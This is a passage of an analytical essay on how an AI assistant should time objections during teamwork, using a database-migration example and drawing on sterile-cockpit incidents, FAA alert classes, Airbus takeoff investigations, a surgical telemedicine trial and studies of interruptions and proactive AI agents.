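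The incident reports in the same paper are better evidence of that, though they can't show how common the problem was. On one flight to Orlando, severe turbulence injured both flight attendants and several passengers. The flight attendants thought the sterile period had begun, so they didn't call the pilots, who learned of the injuries only after parking. If the landing had gone badly, the pilots would have been relying on an injured cabin crew. On another flight, new flight attendants were still standing in the aisle with their service equipment at touchdown. The pilot who reported it blamed training that had taught the attendants not to "bother" the cockpit under any circumstances.

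Chute and Wiener trace the silence partly to unequal penalties. A flight attendant who calls about something trivial risks a rebuke from the captain and perhaps discipline from the airline, while no regulation specifically penalises one who decides not to call. Many flight attendants were also unsure they could describe a fault properly. In the survey, 58% rated themselves "moderately" confident or less about naming visible parts or malfunctions.

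They could even be unsure whether the quiet period had started. A 1988 study that Chute and Wiener cite found ten different signals or procedures for indicating a sterile cockpit, including chimes, engine noises and a count of minutes after takeoff. Some airlines used more than one.

### An AI that has to decide what is essential

Suppose the lead tells the migration assistant to post only essential messages between 22:30 and 22:50. The assistant then has to decide whether each thing it notices is essential, including the suspicious backup. A message about the backup is essential if the file is bad, but an unnecessary interruption if someone has only mislabelled it. The assistant doesn't know which is true, and finding out is the main reason to post.

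The AI might stay silent because most oddly named files are harmless. It might also take "essential" to mean only a short list of emergencies, as the flight attendant in Chicago did. The unequal penalties could reappear when people train and adjust the AI. Users see every unnecessary message and can complain about it, but they may never learn about a warning the AI withheld, especially if nothing went wrong that night. A developer who relies on their complaints could make the AI too quiet.

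An AI trained to be thorough might have the opposite bias and decide that nearly everything is essential. Cross's survey of 263 cabin crew found both mistakes. Most could tell an emergency from a non-emergency, but some would have called the pilots about trivial matters during critical phases of flight, and others would have withheld vital information even when the sterile cockpit rule wasn't in force.

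When Cross surveyed 264 pilots, largely through an online forum, 70% reported that cabin crew had contacted them about non-emergencies during taxi, 57% during the climb below 10,000 feet, and 5% during takeoff. These calls may make later ones less effective. On another question, 37% of the answers indicated that pilots ignored calls from the cabin at least occasionally.

Chute and Wiener wanted the FAA to explain that the sterile cockpit rule was aimed at idle conversation, and that flight attendants didn't need to deliberate over whether information was critical before passing it on. Under their proposal, inspectors would report only blatant breaches. They also quote a model briefing in which an airline captain tells the cabin crew to call about anything that concerns them and promises, "I'll let you know if it's a poor time to talk."

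That promise leaves the timing to the captain, who knows how busy the cockpit is. A lead could likewise tell an AI to report anything that might make the deletion unsafe, and to expect to hear "not now" if the moment is bad. But by the time someone can say "not now," the message has already interrupted them.

An intermediary can make an early objection less disruptive. Chute and Wiener note that older airliners carried a flight engineer, who sat near the cockpit door and usually seemed less busy than the pilots. Flight attendants could take a concern to the engineer, who might pass it to the captain, investigate it or politely dismiss it. Airlines lost that filter when they moved to two-pilot cockpits. In the migration, the assistant could message the lead privately at 22:40. If the lead wasn't also busy, they could look into the backup while the engineer kept merging.

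### A trial of real-time advice

Accidents like Dryden show what can happen when people withhold warnings, but not how much good frequent warnings would do, because nobody investigates flights on which a warning would have changed nothing. A large surgical trial comes closer to measuring this, with discouraging results.

Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis set up a monitoring room called the Anesthesiology Control Tower, where an anaesthetist and a few colleagues could follow every operation under way in the hospital's main operating rooms. Software showed them live data from the patients' monitors, alerts about possible problems and machine-learning forecasts of each patient's risk of complications. When they saw something that needed attention, they could send advice to the anaesthesia staff in the operating room by secure message or phone. A person therefore reviewed the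 software's output before it reached the operating room.

*Effect of telemedicine support for intraoperative anaesthesia care on postoperative outcomes* (King, Fritz and colleagues, 2025) reports on 71,927 patients who had surgery between July 2019 and January 2023. Each day, the researchers randomly assigned every operating room either to receive telemedicine support or to work as usual. The supported group had 35,302 patients and the usual-care group had 36,625. A preliminary count of the same total had put 35,956 patients in the supported group and 35,971 in usual care, but the conclusions stayed the same after the revision.

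| Outcome | With support | Usual care | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.01 (0.87–1.16) |
| Respiratory failure | 3.2% | 3.2% | 0.98 (0.88–1.09) |
| Acute kidney injury | 7.0% | 7.1% | 0.99 (0.92–1.06) |
| Delirium in intensive care | 32.6% | 32.1% | 1.02 (0.94–1.10) |

A relative risk of 1 means no difference between the groups. The intervals are narrow enough to make a large average benefit unlikely. For example, the kidney injury results are hard to reconcile with a reduction of more than about 8%.

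However, the control tower staff reviewed only 11,812 of the supported cases, about a third, and delivered alerts for 2,044 patients, or 5.8% of everyone in the supported rooms. King and colleagues compared all patients in those rooms with all patients in the others, whether or not an alert had arrived. If the 2,044 patients faced the average 1.8% risk of death and the alerts prevented a third of their deaths, the alerts would have saved about 12 lives in a group in which 630 people died. That is far too few for the trial to distinguish from chance.

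These figures count the alerts that staff delivered, not how often the anaesthetist changed anything as a result. In an earlier trial of the same service, *An Intraoperative Telemedicine Program to Improve Perioperative Quality Measures*, King, Gregory and colleagues (2023) randomised 26,254 patients. Staff who had the service's support measured blood glucose more often during surgery in patients with diabetes, so at least some of the advice apparently changed what they did. The support did not significantly reduce high blood sugar or low body temperature after surgery.

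The hospital may also have had little room to improve. Its anaesthetists usually supervised only two or three nurse anaesthetists at a time, and a clinic had assessed about 90% of patients before surgery. The most common alerts were only weakly related to the four outcomes. Many clinicians worked in both rooms with alerts and usual-care rooms, so what they learned from the alerts could have helped usual-care patients too.

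The trial is a reason to expect little benefit from an AI that gives a competent, well-staffed team frequent advice on routine matters. It doesn't show whether immediate warnings are better than delayed ones, because the researchers compared advice only with no advice.

The trial also did not test the most urgent warnings, because the researchers did not think it ethical to withhold them. If the control tower staff saw imminent danger to a usual-care patient, such as a failure in the delivery of anaesthetic gas, they contacted that operating room too. On days with complete surviving logs, they contacted the operating room about alerts in 238 of 31,938 usual-care cases (0.7%).

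## The case for a threshold that changes with urgency and phase

Defenders of checkpoints allow exceptions for emergencies, and most people who favour immediate objections would accept that news of a bounced email can wait. A middle position replaces the rule and its exceptions with a comparison. The AI speaks at once if waiting would do more harm than interrupting, and otherwise it keeps the objection for a better moment. The balance can change within minutes, because waiting becomes more dangerous as the team approaches a step it can't undo, and interrupting becomes riskier when someone is doing delicate work.

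Airliners already have alerting systems that work roughly like this.

### Warnings, cautions and advisories

The US rule on cockpit alerts in large aircraft, set out in the FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), has been in force since January 2011. It requires manufacturers to sort every alert into one of three classes by how soon the crew needs to know about a problem and how soon they may need to act.

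| Class | When the crew must know | When the crew must act | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediately | Immediately | Red, with cues to at least two senses, such as a light and a sound |
| Caution | Immediately | Later | Amber or yellow, with cues to at least two senses |
| Advisory | No fixed time | Possibly later | Any colour except red or green, usually as text |

Cautions are useful for thinking about an AI because pilots learn of the fault immediately but can finish what they are doing before they deal with it. An advisory doesn't need to catch their attention. The FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), a circular that describes one acceptable way to comply with the rule, recommends putting advisories where pilots regularly look.

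Some dangers leave the crew no time to hear a general alarm and then check a screen, so the FAA wants windshear (a sudden change in the wind) and approaching terrain each to have its own voice message or tone. Under the same FAA circular, only one alert should sound at a time, and it should finish before the next begins, unless that delay would keep the crew from responding in time to something more urgent. An AI could likewise let people finish talking before it raises an objection, unless waiting would keep them from responding in time to something more urgent.

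Designers may need to move an alert into a higher class in some phases of flight. The suspicious backup in the database migration would move up similarly, because the file stays the same while the team has less and less time to act. At 22:40 it is an advisory, because the team can hear about it later and still reopen on time. By about 22:50 it is a caution, because someone should know now but has a few minutes to look into it. At 23:05 it is a warning, because the engineer is about to delete the old database.

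Manufacturers can also hold an alert back. The FAA recommends this when the alert could create a hazard by distracting the crew or prompting a response, when the crew doesn't need the information, or when one higher-level alert can replace several caused by the same fault. It expects manufacturers to show, through analyses and tests, that the delay doesn't harm safety.

An AI could also follow the circular's advice on hidden messages. If pilots inhibit an alert themselves, the cockpit should show this clearly for as long as the alert is inhibited. If they clear a message while the fault persists, they should be able to see that it has been stored and recall it. The migration assistant could keep a pinned note in the channel reading "1 item held for 23:00", which the lead could open at any time. The engineer wouldn't have to read it, and the objection would still be there if the assistant's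 session crashed.

### One takeoff in an Airbus A330

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau describes the alerts on an Airbus A330 airliner in *Airspeed indication failure on take-off involving Airbus A330, 9M-MTK* (2022). The aircraft's flight warning computer divides each flight into ten phases and holds back most warnings and cautions during some of them, including takeoff, so that the alerts don't distract the pilots from more urgent tasks.

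Early in the takeoff run, the computer alerts the pilots to a fault in any of the three units that process airspeed data. Once the aircraft reaches 80 knots, the computer withholds those alerts as long as valid airspeed is available. At 80 knots it also activates a different caution, which sounds if one airspeed reading differs from the median of the three by more than 16 knots for at least ten seconds. At 100 knots, the pilots compare their airspeed readings aloud.

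Fire warnings for the engines and the auxiliary power unit, a small extra turbine, can sound until the aircraft reaches V1, the decision speed. Beyond V1, the pilots can no longer count on stopping safely if they abandon the takeoff. From then until 15 seconds after lift-off, the computer holds back even the fire warnings. A held alert appears in the next phase that permits it, but only if the fault is still there.

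Pilots abandon a takeoff for fewer reasons as the aircraft accelerates, because stopping gets harder. An aircraft has nearly four times as much kinetic energy at 157 knots as at 80, and less runway left to stop on. US Airways gave its A320 pilots one set of conditions for rejecting a takeoff below 80 knots and another between 80 knots and V1. It gave them no guidance for rejecting a takeoff above V1, because by then they should be committed to flying.

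This probably explains the treatment of the fire warning. At 60 knots, a crew that learns of an engine fire can still stop. Just after V1, they will take off whether or not the engine is burning. Delaying the warning by perhaps 20 seconds then does little harm, while an immediate alarm might startle them into braking with too little runway left. Even a very serious message can therefore be better delivered a few seconds later.

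### Two takeoffs on which the alerts fell short

The A330 that the ATSB investigated, operated by Malaysia Airlines, left Brisbane on the night of 18 July 2018 with 229 people aboard. An engineer had covered its three airspeed probes to keep wasps from nesting in them, and nobody had removed the covers. At 50 knots, a red flag replaced the airspeed on both pilots' displays, but no sound accompanied it. The caution for inconsistent airspeed readings was little help because it compares the three readings, and all three probes were covered.

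The captain, who was monitoring the instruments, didn't announce the problem assertively or say clearly what it was. The flags appeared early enough for the crew to stop, but by the time the pilots responded, they were going too fast to do so safely. They took off without valid airspeed, circled while they worked through the problem, and landed back at Brisbane using a backup display and help from air traffic control. The ATSB found that alerts about unreliable airspeed were either unavailable during takeoff or not prominent enough to make the problem and its importance obvious.

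An A320 takeoff from Philadelphia on 13 March 2014 went wrong in nearly the opposite way. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* on US Airways Flight 1702, the first officer entered the wrong runway into the flight computer. She corrected it less than half a minute before the takeoff run, but didn't re-enter the takeoff speeds or the temperature setting needed for a takeoff at reduced thrust. At about 56 knots, a chime sounded and a message appeared because the thrust levers weren't set correctly. The remedy was to push them fully forward, but the captain said "they're set", moved them briefly and put them back.

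Because of the levers' position, the flight warning computer then failed to register a takeoff, and when the aircraft passed 80 knots it switched to the phase for a landing roll. A voice began repeating "RETARD" and continued for the rest of the cockpit recording. The callout normally means the pilot should bring the levers back to idle just before touchdown. The captain had never heard it during a takeoff and didn't know what it meant. Airbus had explained in a 2008 bulletin that this could happen, but neither its manuals nor the airline's included instructions for how to respond.

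The captain kept going and raised the nose at 164 knots, past the V1 of 157 knots. He then decided the aircraft was unsafe and tried to stop. The aircraft bounced to about 15 feet and came down on its tail, and the nose gear collapsed. Two passengers reported minor injuries. The NTSB gave the captain's decision to stop as the probable cause and criticised the crew for not following procedures. It thought the series of alerts and the missing speed calls had probably made him more worried about the aircraft. Simulator tests indicated that the aircraft could have flown.

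Alerts that depend on the phase of flight work only if the machine identifies the phase correctly. An AI reading a chat channel has far less information for judging the phase than a computer connected to the engines and landing gear. If the engineer posts nothing for ten minutes, they may have finished the merge or may be concentrating on its hardest part.

### A rule for speaking now

The classes and inhibitions determine how each alert is handled, but an AI also needs a way to decide what to do about an unfamiliar problem. The usual starting point is the work on mixed-initiative interfaces, in which either the user or the software can take the next step. *See, Foresee, Act* (Zhang, Min and colleagues, 2026) credits a 1999 paper by computer scientist Eric Horvitz with the idea of weighing the benefits of assistance against uncertainty and the drawbacks of interrupting.

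A simple version for objections needs four quantities. Let p be the probability that the AI's concern is right. Let D be the extra harm that a real problem will do if the AI raises it at the next checkpoint instead of now. C-now is the cost of interrupting the team now, and C-checkpoint is the cost of taking up its time at the checkpoint. The AI should speak now if

p × D > C-now − C-checkpoint

A real problem does harm H if the AI raises it now and H + D if the AI waits until the checkpoint. Including the disruption from interrupting, the expected harm is C-now + p × H for speaking now and C-checkpoint + p × (H + D) for waiting. The p × H cancels, so the choice depends on whether the expected extra harm from waiting, p × D, is greater than the extra disruption from interrupting now, C-now − C-checkpoint. C-now isn't multiplied by p because the interruption disrupts the team whether or not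 the concern is right.

Dividing by D gives the threshold, the lowest probability at which the AI should interrupt. The table applies it to the database migration. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. In the first three rows, the lead has moved the deletion to 22:55, so the 23:00 check comes too late to prevent it. In the last row, the deletion comes after the check, as originally scheduled.

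| When the AI notices the backup | D | C-now | C-checkpoint | Speak now if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During copying, before the merge | 100 | 10 | 2 | 8% |
| During the merge | 100 | 60 | 2 | 58% |
| During the merge, with a larger estimate of the loss | 10,000 | 60 | 2 | 0.58% |
| During the merge, original schedule | 5 | 60 | 2 | Never |

During copying, the engineer is mostly waiting for the script, so an interruption does little harm and an 8% suspicion is enough to justify one. During the merge, the suspicion would have to reach 58%. Under the original schedule, waiting risks only a five-minute delay in reopening, which is listed in the table as a harm of 5. Even certainty wouldn't justify an interruption during the merge then, because its harm is 58 greater than that of a question at the check.

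A threshold of 58% seems too high. An AI that thought the backup was as likely as not to be bad would say nothing, even though the team was about to delete what may be the only good copy of its data. The arithmetic is right, but D is too low, because losing a customer database is surely more than twice as bad as disturbing someone's merge. If D is 10,000, the threshold falls to about half a percent, and the delicacy of the merge hardly matters. So the phase of work can decide when to object if the stakes are moderate, but when a loss would be both irreversible and very large, almost any credible suspicion justifies speaking. That is close to the view that an AI should always object immediately.

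The low D in the last row also depends on the check taking place. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the team, running late, skips the check and goes straight to the deletion, and that the AI would then stay silent and the loss would be 10,000. D then rises from 5 to about 205, and the threshold during the merge falls from "never" to 28%. An AI can safely leave a serious objection for a checkpoint only if the checkpoint is very dependable.

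C-now should include both the engineer's lost minutes and the added risk that, after a needless interruption, the team will ignore a later one. The FAA warns of the same risk from false and nuisance alerts. An AI that counts only the immediate disturbance will therefore interrupt too often. Experiments on office work give some idea of how large that disturbance is.

### Fixed thresholds and forecasts of silence

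Some systems that offer help unasked use one threshold for everything. In *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a small program that processes a record of what someone does on their computer and calls a language model when it estimates at least a 50% chance that help is warranted. They used the same 50% threshold for every event and with all 14 language models they tried.

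On their benchmark, this arrangement raised the models' F1 score, which combines false alarms and missed chances to help, by 16.7 points on average. In a narrower comparison that isolates the decision about when to speak, waking the model only above the threshold, instead of at every event, raised the score by 3.2 points. That is a real gain, but an F1 score doesn't reflect how busy the user was or how much was at stake.

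In the first two rows of the table, a 50% threshold can make the AI stay silent when it should interrupt and interrupt when it should stay silent. If it were 20% sure of a problem during copying, it would say nothing, accepting an expected loss of 20 to avoid an interruption that loses only 8. If it were 55% sure during the merge, it would interrupt, losing 58 to avoid an expected loss of 55. The second mistake is small, but the first could happen many times a night.

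Zhang and colleagues tested something closer to the full comparison, but in a retail setting. Their assistant analyses short video clips of shoppers and chooses whether to greet them, ask a question, give information, recommend a product or hold back. It first forecasts the likely result of each option, including holding back. On 509 test cases, it picked the preferred action 63.7% of the time, compared with 45.4% without forecasts. Removing only the forecast for holding back reduced accuracy to 47.9%, which eliminated most of the gain.

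The result suggests that a model should work out the consequences of staying silent as well as of speaking, but it is weak evidence about real interruptions. Most of the training examples were synthetic, and the researchers scored answers against labels based on rules and expert review, not by whether customers were better served. Two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored about 69% on the same cases, higher than the specialised system.

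### Waiting, but only up to a limit

An AI can also object at any moment between noticing a problem and reaching the checkpoint, and a breakpoint in the person's work is often a better time than either. In the version of the migration with the deletion at 22:55, an AI that notices the problem with the backup at 22:40 could wait for the engineer to finish merging, object at 22:50, and still leave five minutes for someone to stop the deletion.

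If the merge runs late and the AI simply waits until the engineer is free, it may still be waiting when the deletion starts. Bounded deferral, which Horvitz and colleagues proposed for email and other computer notifications, avoids this by adding a deadline to the wait.

The deadline for raising an objection depends on the work that remains. In the original schedule, someone has to start a new backup by 22:55 for the service to reopen at midnight. If the lead needs five minutes to open the file and decide, the AI has to speak by 22:50.

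Whether the AI should interrupt to meet that deadline again depends on p. Suppose an objection between 22:50 and 22:55, when the merge is over, would do 4 units of harm, compared with 2 at the check. If the backup is bad, the earlier objection would avoid a delay that does 5 units of harm. The AI should then object early only if p is above 40%, which is the extra 2 units divided by 5. An AI that thinks the file is probably just mislabelled can leave it for the 23:00 check. It still needs a second, absolute deadline just before the deletion. If nobody has held the check by then, it should object even if its suspicion is slight.

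Other problems have no single deadline, because the harm grows steadily. Suppose the AI is 70% sure the script is writing the wrong postcode into 20 records a minute, and repairing each record counts as a loss of 0.1. Waiting adds an expected loss of 1.4 a minute. Holding the message until the engineer reaches a breakpoint reduces the loss from interrupting by 56, from 60 to 4, so the AI should wait up to 40 minutes for one. If the script is spoiling 200 records a minute, the limit is 4 minutes. With ten minutes of merging left, the AI should wait in the first case and interrupt in the second.

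The AI also has to redo the calculation when something changes. If the engineer mentions at 22:46 that the backup is compressed, p drops. If the lead decides at 22:46 to delete the old database early, the deadline the AI worked out at 22:40 is useless. Airbus's fire warning is a simpler case, because the hold after V1 lasts only seconds and ends 15 seconds after lift-off.

### Where the numbers come from

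The formula is simple, but the numbers to put into it are hard to find. An AI might put p at 10% for each of a hundred concerns when only two are real. With the figures for the copying phase, it would lose 800 to interruptions and prevent 200 worth of harm. If ten were real, the same interruptions would prevent 1,000 worth of harm and be worthwhile. The team can't tell from a single message whether an AI's 10% estimates are accurate.

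A company could compare the AI's estimates with what happened. Checkpoints would help, because the AI would raise the concerns it had held back and someone would find out which were real. But a company that moves its customer database once every few years will never collect a hundred comparable cases. It would have to rely on the AI's record on other kinds of work, where the AI's estimates may be better or worse.

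D can be even harder to estimate. The assistant may not know that the deletion is scheduled for 22:55 unless someone has said so in the channel. It may also not know that another team keeps its own copy of the database, which would make the loss small. Uncertainty about D also tends to push an AI towards speaking. If it allows even a 1% chance that a problem could cause a loss of 10,000, that alone adds 100 to D. An AI that readily imagines disasters could justify almost any interruption this way.

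The lead could supply some of this information in advance by telling the assistant at Friday's review which steps nobody can undo, when each is due and what other copies exist. Surgeons do something similar when they tell the team before an incision which steps could cause rapid bleeding. The assistant would still have to estimate the chance that a file is bad, but it wouldn't have to guess what happens if the file is needed.

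Before anyone flies, designers of cockpit alerts make nearly all the decisions about which conditions deserve an alert, how urgent each one is and when to hold it back. The FAA expects them to document their reasons and evaluate the alerts with pilots of varied backgrounds. Pilots also train for the alerts and have checklists for many of them. Despite this preparation, the alerts at Brisbane were too weak, and an alert at Philadelphia sounded in the wrong phase of flight.

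A general assistant will meet problems that nobody put on a list, such as a backup with the name of a test database. It has to judge the urgency itself, within seconds, and then explain the problem to people who have no checklist for it. The engineer also can't predict when the assistant will interrupt, because that depends on estimates they can't see. They therefore can't stop checking the channel, as a fixed schedule would let them do.

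A team could combine the two approaches by agreeing at the briefing on a class for each problem it can foresee and having the AI use the formula for everything else. The AI could raise a listed problem's class if circumstances changed, but only the lead could lower it. This rule would protect the team from an AI that finds reasons not to give a warning, but not from one that interrupts too much.

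## The case for letting the group decide when the AI speaks

An AI that applies an urgency threshold decides for itself when to speak, using estimates the team can't see. The people doing the work could decide instead. The AI would signal that it has something to say and wait for someone to ask. In the database migration, the assistant would put a marker in the channel at 22:40, and the lead or the engineer would open it when they had a moment. A team can also write timing rules in advance for the AI to follow.

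### What each side knows

The threshold formula depends on the harm from interrupting now and the extra harm from waiting. The engineer can judge the first better than the assistant, which can only guess from the chat how the merge is going. The assistant has better information about the second because it has read the log. If its marker shows what is at stake, the engineer has both and can decide when the assistant should speak.

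Groups also differ, and the same group may want different things at different times. *ChatMuse* (2026) describes an assistant that offers summaries, background facts and topics to small groups talking in person, and concludes that one fixed level of initiative may not suit every user or every stage of a conversation.

An AI can also keep its concerns in a silent, visible queue beside the channel and carry on reading logs while it waits to speak. A nurse who waits with a hand up for twenty minutes, by contrast, is a distraction and can't do much else.

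### Four ways to coordinate an interruption

*The Scope and Importance of Human Interruption in Human–Computer Interaction Design* (2002), by the computer scientist Daniel McFarlane and Kara Latorella of NASA, defines McFarlane's four ways for a machine to time an interruption. An immediate interruption comes as soon as possible. In a negotiated interruption, the machine signals that it has a message, and the person decides when to receive it. A mediated interruption goes through a broker, usually another program, that estimates when the person is free. A scheduled interruption comes at a time arranged beforehand.

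Each of them resembles a practice in aviation or surgery, and each gives the migration assistant a different way to handle the backup.

| Way | Similar practices | What the assistant does at 22:40 |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | A monitoring pilot's callout | Posts the objection |
| Negotiated | A surgeon choosing the moment for a StOP? briefing | Shows a marker and waits for someone to open it |
| Mediated | Alert inhibition; the flight engineer who filtered messages from the cabin | Estimates how busy the engineer is and holds the objection until the merge seems to be over |
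| Scheduled | The briefing and the time-out | Holds the objection for the 23:00 check |

An AI that raises a hand and waits for the group to call on it is making a negotiated interruption. Timing rules written by the team are closer to mediation, in which a broker decides when to interrupt, except that the people being interrupted have told the broker how to decide.

### An experiment with falling diplomats

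*Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (McFarlane, 2002) tested the four methods on 36 volunteers, mostly engineering students. They played a video game in which diplomats jumped from an embassy and the player moved stretcher-bearers to catch them. Each diplomat had to bounce three times, in three different places, to survive. Now and then a second task, matching a shape by colour or by form, covered the screen while the game kept running underneath.

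Every volunteer tried every method and also did each task on its own. After about an hour of practice, they played two rounds of four and a half minutes in each condition. Rounds that combined the tasks had 59 jumpers and 80 matches. In the immediate version, matches appeared as they arose. In the negotiated version, a blank match flashed for 150 milliseconds, and the player pressed a key whenever they wanted to start. The mediated version counted the jumpers on screen and held most matches until there were few jumpers. The scheduled version released the accumulated matches every 25 seconds.

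| Measure | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomats saved | Negotiated | Scheduled |
| Key presses per diplomat saved | Negotiated, mediated | Immediate, scheduled |
| Accuracy on matches | All except immediate | Immediate |
| Matches completed | Immediate, mediated | Negotiated, scheduled |
| Promptness in dealing with matches | Immediate | Negotiated, scheduled |
| Players' preference | Negotiated, mediated | Immediate, scheduled |

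McFarlane concluded that negotiation was the best method overall, but that immediate interruption is better when small delays in handling the interruption are critical. Players who chose when to handle interruptions did the main job best, but they also delayed or missed more matches.

The poor result for schedules is weak evidence against the time-out, because players had to leave a game that went on without them, whereas a surgical team stops work for its checkpoint.

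McFarlane also watched how people used their freedom. Some seemed to track the game mentally and fitted single matches into gaps they had predicted. Others fought to save every jumper while the queue grew, then cleared the whole queue once the screen was nearly empty. He presents these as observations, not statistical findings, but they suggest that some people choose the moment better than others.

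In the mediated version, jumpers fell to their deaths while the player was busy with matches, which left the screen empty. The program treated the empty screen as a sign of low workload and sent more matches. An AI assistant could make the same mistake by treating a quiet channel as a sign of free time and interrupting an engineer who has gone quiet because the merge is going badly.

Seventeen players preferred negotiation, seven mediation, six immediate interruption and five the schedule. One gave no valid ranking. Nine of the 36 players put negotiation third or last. Players tended to save the most diplomats with the method they liked best, but their ratings of their own skill before the experiment did not predict how well they would do. People seem to judge an arrangement better after trying it, so a team should expect to revise its first choice.

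The players faced a match every three or four seconds on average, far more often than people would tolerate interruptions from an assistant. McFarlane cites a study of office workers who took phone calls as they came when there were few, and negotiated only when calls were frequent. An AI that has one concern in an evening may not need a queue. All the matches were also equally important, and the flash showed only that one had arrived, so the experiment can't show how well people choose when one of the waiting items is urgent, or when the signal marks it as urgent.

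### What groups asked of Koala

In *Controlling AI Agent Participation in Group Conversations*, Houde, Brimijoin and colleagues (2025) at IBM built Koala, a language-model assistant that took part in brainstorming on Slack, a workplace chat service. Six groups of three IBM colleagues brainstormed for three minutes at a time. They worked first without Koala, then with a reactive version that answered only when someone addressed it by name, and finally with a proactive version. The proactive version drafted a reply to a message, scored the draft for its value to the conversation, and posted it if the score was high enough.

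Thirteen of the 18 participants preferred the reactive version, and nobody preferred to work without Koala. People in all six groups found the proactive version distracting. One compared it to "a pedantic student who wouldn't create space for others to participate". Another found it hard to build on colleagues' ideas because everything moved so fast.

People had no controls for Koala, so they tried talking to it. One participant wrote, "koala - leave the rest to us, ok?" and later told it that the group would ask if they needed it. Others wanted more from it, and in the reactive round one asked it to help choose the three best ideas.

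Their suggestions for improvement differed too. One person wanted Koala to wait long enough for people to answer first, and another wanted a way to switch it off temporarily. A third wanted it to ask permission before posting its top three ideas, much as a person raises a hand before speaking.

Houde and colleagues then built a second version with a settings panel that any member could open at any time. A group could switch Koala between reactive and proactive behaviour, or set how valuable a reply had to be before Koala posted it, at 50, 75 or 90 on its own 100-point scale. The group could also send replies to a side thread and shorten messages of more than 1,000 characters. Nine months after the first study, 14 of the participants returned to try it. They found the controls very useful and wanted more of them. Based on the two studies, Houde and colleagues suggested that a group may want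 to control when the AI contributes, what it contributes and where its messages appear. They also asked who may change the settings, which matters if members disagree about timing.

Some of the demand for control may have been a reaction to a clumsy assistant. The first Koala ran on Llama 2, a model from 2023. The second had a newer model and better instructions, and participants noticed that it had better timing and kept to the topic. The proactive round also always came last. More importantly, the migration team could lose its database by silencing the assistant, whereas a brainstorming group would lose only some ideas. So a preference for an assistant that waits for questions is weak evidence of how people would want it to deliver a warning.

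*I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026) compares several ways of placing an AI agent in a discussion between two people. When the agent sat at the table and the pair had no controls, they had to manage it in conversation, with phrases such as "Hold up, Lisa." When it waited outside until they invited it in, pairs often developed their own ideas first, and the agent ended up remixing them. That may be fine for brainstorming, but if the agent had seen a flaw in the pair's starting assumption, it would have had to wait while they built on that assumption.

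### Rules that people write for themselves

People can also decide in advance what should prompt the AI to speak. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, Zhang, Davis and colleagues (2026) had 16 people spend a week using a text editor that let them create their own AI partners. For each partner, the user wrote a role, such as finding weak evidence, and chose an event, such as a pause, the end of a sentence or the selection of some text. The user also wrote a condition in their own words, for example that the paragraph makes a claim without an example. When the event occurred, the software checked the condition to decide whether the partner should step in.

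The two parts are useful because an event alone is ambiguous. A writer who pauses may be concentrating, out of ideas or rereading the last paragraph.

Participants used the settings to work out in advance where they were likely to have trouble and what help they would want there. Once they were writing, they often ignored the suggestions to keep their flow. They found the partners less intrusive when a suggestion appeared as a small visual cue and didn't tell them what to do.

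The migration team could write a similar rule at Friday's review. It might tell the assistant to speak once the engineer posts that the merge is finished, but only about concerns that affect the deletion. The assistant would then raise the backup at 22:50 and leave the bounced email for later. Because the engineer would have read the rule, they could predict when the assistant would speak, which they couldn't do if it used a private threshold. But if the engineer forgets to post the message, the rule won't prompt the assistant to speak.

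### A raised hand that nobody sees

The main objection to this position is that the people who most need the warning may be the least likely to ask for it. The assistant hesitates to interrupt because the engineer is absorbed in the merge, but for the same reason the engineer may not notice a marker. Even someone who sees it may not know that the matter is urgent, and will reasonably finish the current task first. McFarlane's players let matches wait even though they knew that the matches counted as much as the game.

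Kotalwar, Purkayastha and colleagues (2026) note in *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics* that the learners who most need help are often the least able to recognise and express that need. They randomly assigned 117 adults to one of three versions of an AI calculus tutor, one of which watched the learner's handwriting through a phone camera and could speak first. Learners who received unrequested help rated it as supportive, and about a third wanted it more often. Scores afterwards did not differ detectably between the versions, although an exploratory analysis hinted that learners who knew little beforehand might have gained from the unrequested help. People learning calculus have come for help, so they may welcome interjections that a busy engineer would not, but the ratings suggest that people do not always want an AI to wait.

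Calling on the AI doesn't guarantee that people will take it seriously either. Houtti and colleagues (2025) tested an AI co-host meant to make participation in meetings more equal. People preferred a version that asked before intervening over a fully autonomous one, but they still explained away its criticism.

Defenders of the raised hand can answer much of this by making the signal more informative. The assistant's marker could read, "Possible bad backup. Affects the deletion. Decide by 22:50." This is nearly as long as the objection itself, so in a text channel signalling differs from speaking only in whether the message makes a noise or covers the screen. The team could also ask the lead, who isn't merging records, to watch the queue.

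The AI should also have a short list of matters that override the queue. McFarlane's exception supports this, since immediate interruption did best where promptness mattered. The list should describe consequences rather than types of problem. The flight attendant in Chicago thought only of fires and problem passengers, and so had no category for a noisy door. "Anything that could leave us without a usable copy of the database" would cover a mislabelled backup, a full disk and faults that nobody had imagined on Friday.

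The marker also needs deadlines, as in bounded deferral. If nobody has opened the marker by 22:50, the assistant should message the lead directly. It should interrupt if the engineer is about to delete the old database before the question is resolved.

These additions give some of the judgment back to the AI, which has to decide whether each item belongs on the list and how serious it is. People can check part of that judgment as they go. If the assistant marks a bounced email as critical, the lead will see the mistake on opening it and can correct the assistant. An item wrongly marked as minor is harder to catch because people may never open it. The team should therefore go through everything left in the queue at the 23:00 check, including the items marked as minor.

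## What an interruption costs and how far the moment matters

The four positions on when an AI should object differ partly because they rest on different assumptions about how much harm a badly timed interruption does. In the database migration, the figure of 60 for the harm of interrupting the engineer's merge was only an illustration. Studies of pilots, surgical teams, office workers and programmers give some idea of the real harm. Most of them concern talk or messages unrelated to the work, so they are better evidence about interruptions in general than about objections.

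### Errors after cockpit conversation

Altitude deviations made up almost half the problems in the 63 incident reports Sumwalt reviewed. Course deviations accounted for 14%, and so did runway transgressions, in which an aircraft is on a runway when it shouldn't be. In 8% of the cases the crew took off or landed without clearance, and 2% were near-collisions in the air. The most common cause was conversation between the pilots, and five reports described conversation with someone riding in the cockpit's spare seat. An accident summary printed with the review describes a Dash 7 airliner that hit high ground during an approach, killing 36 people. The pilot had been talking to a passenger in the spare seat, and the aircraft was at 560 feet where the minimum was 1,200.

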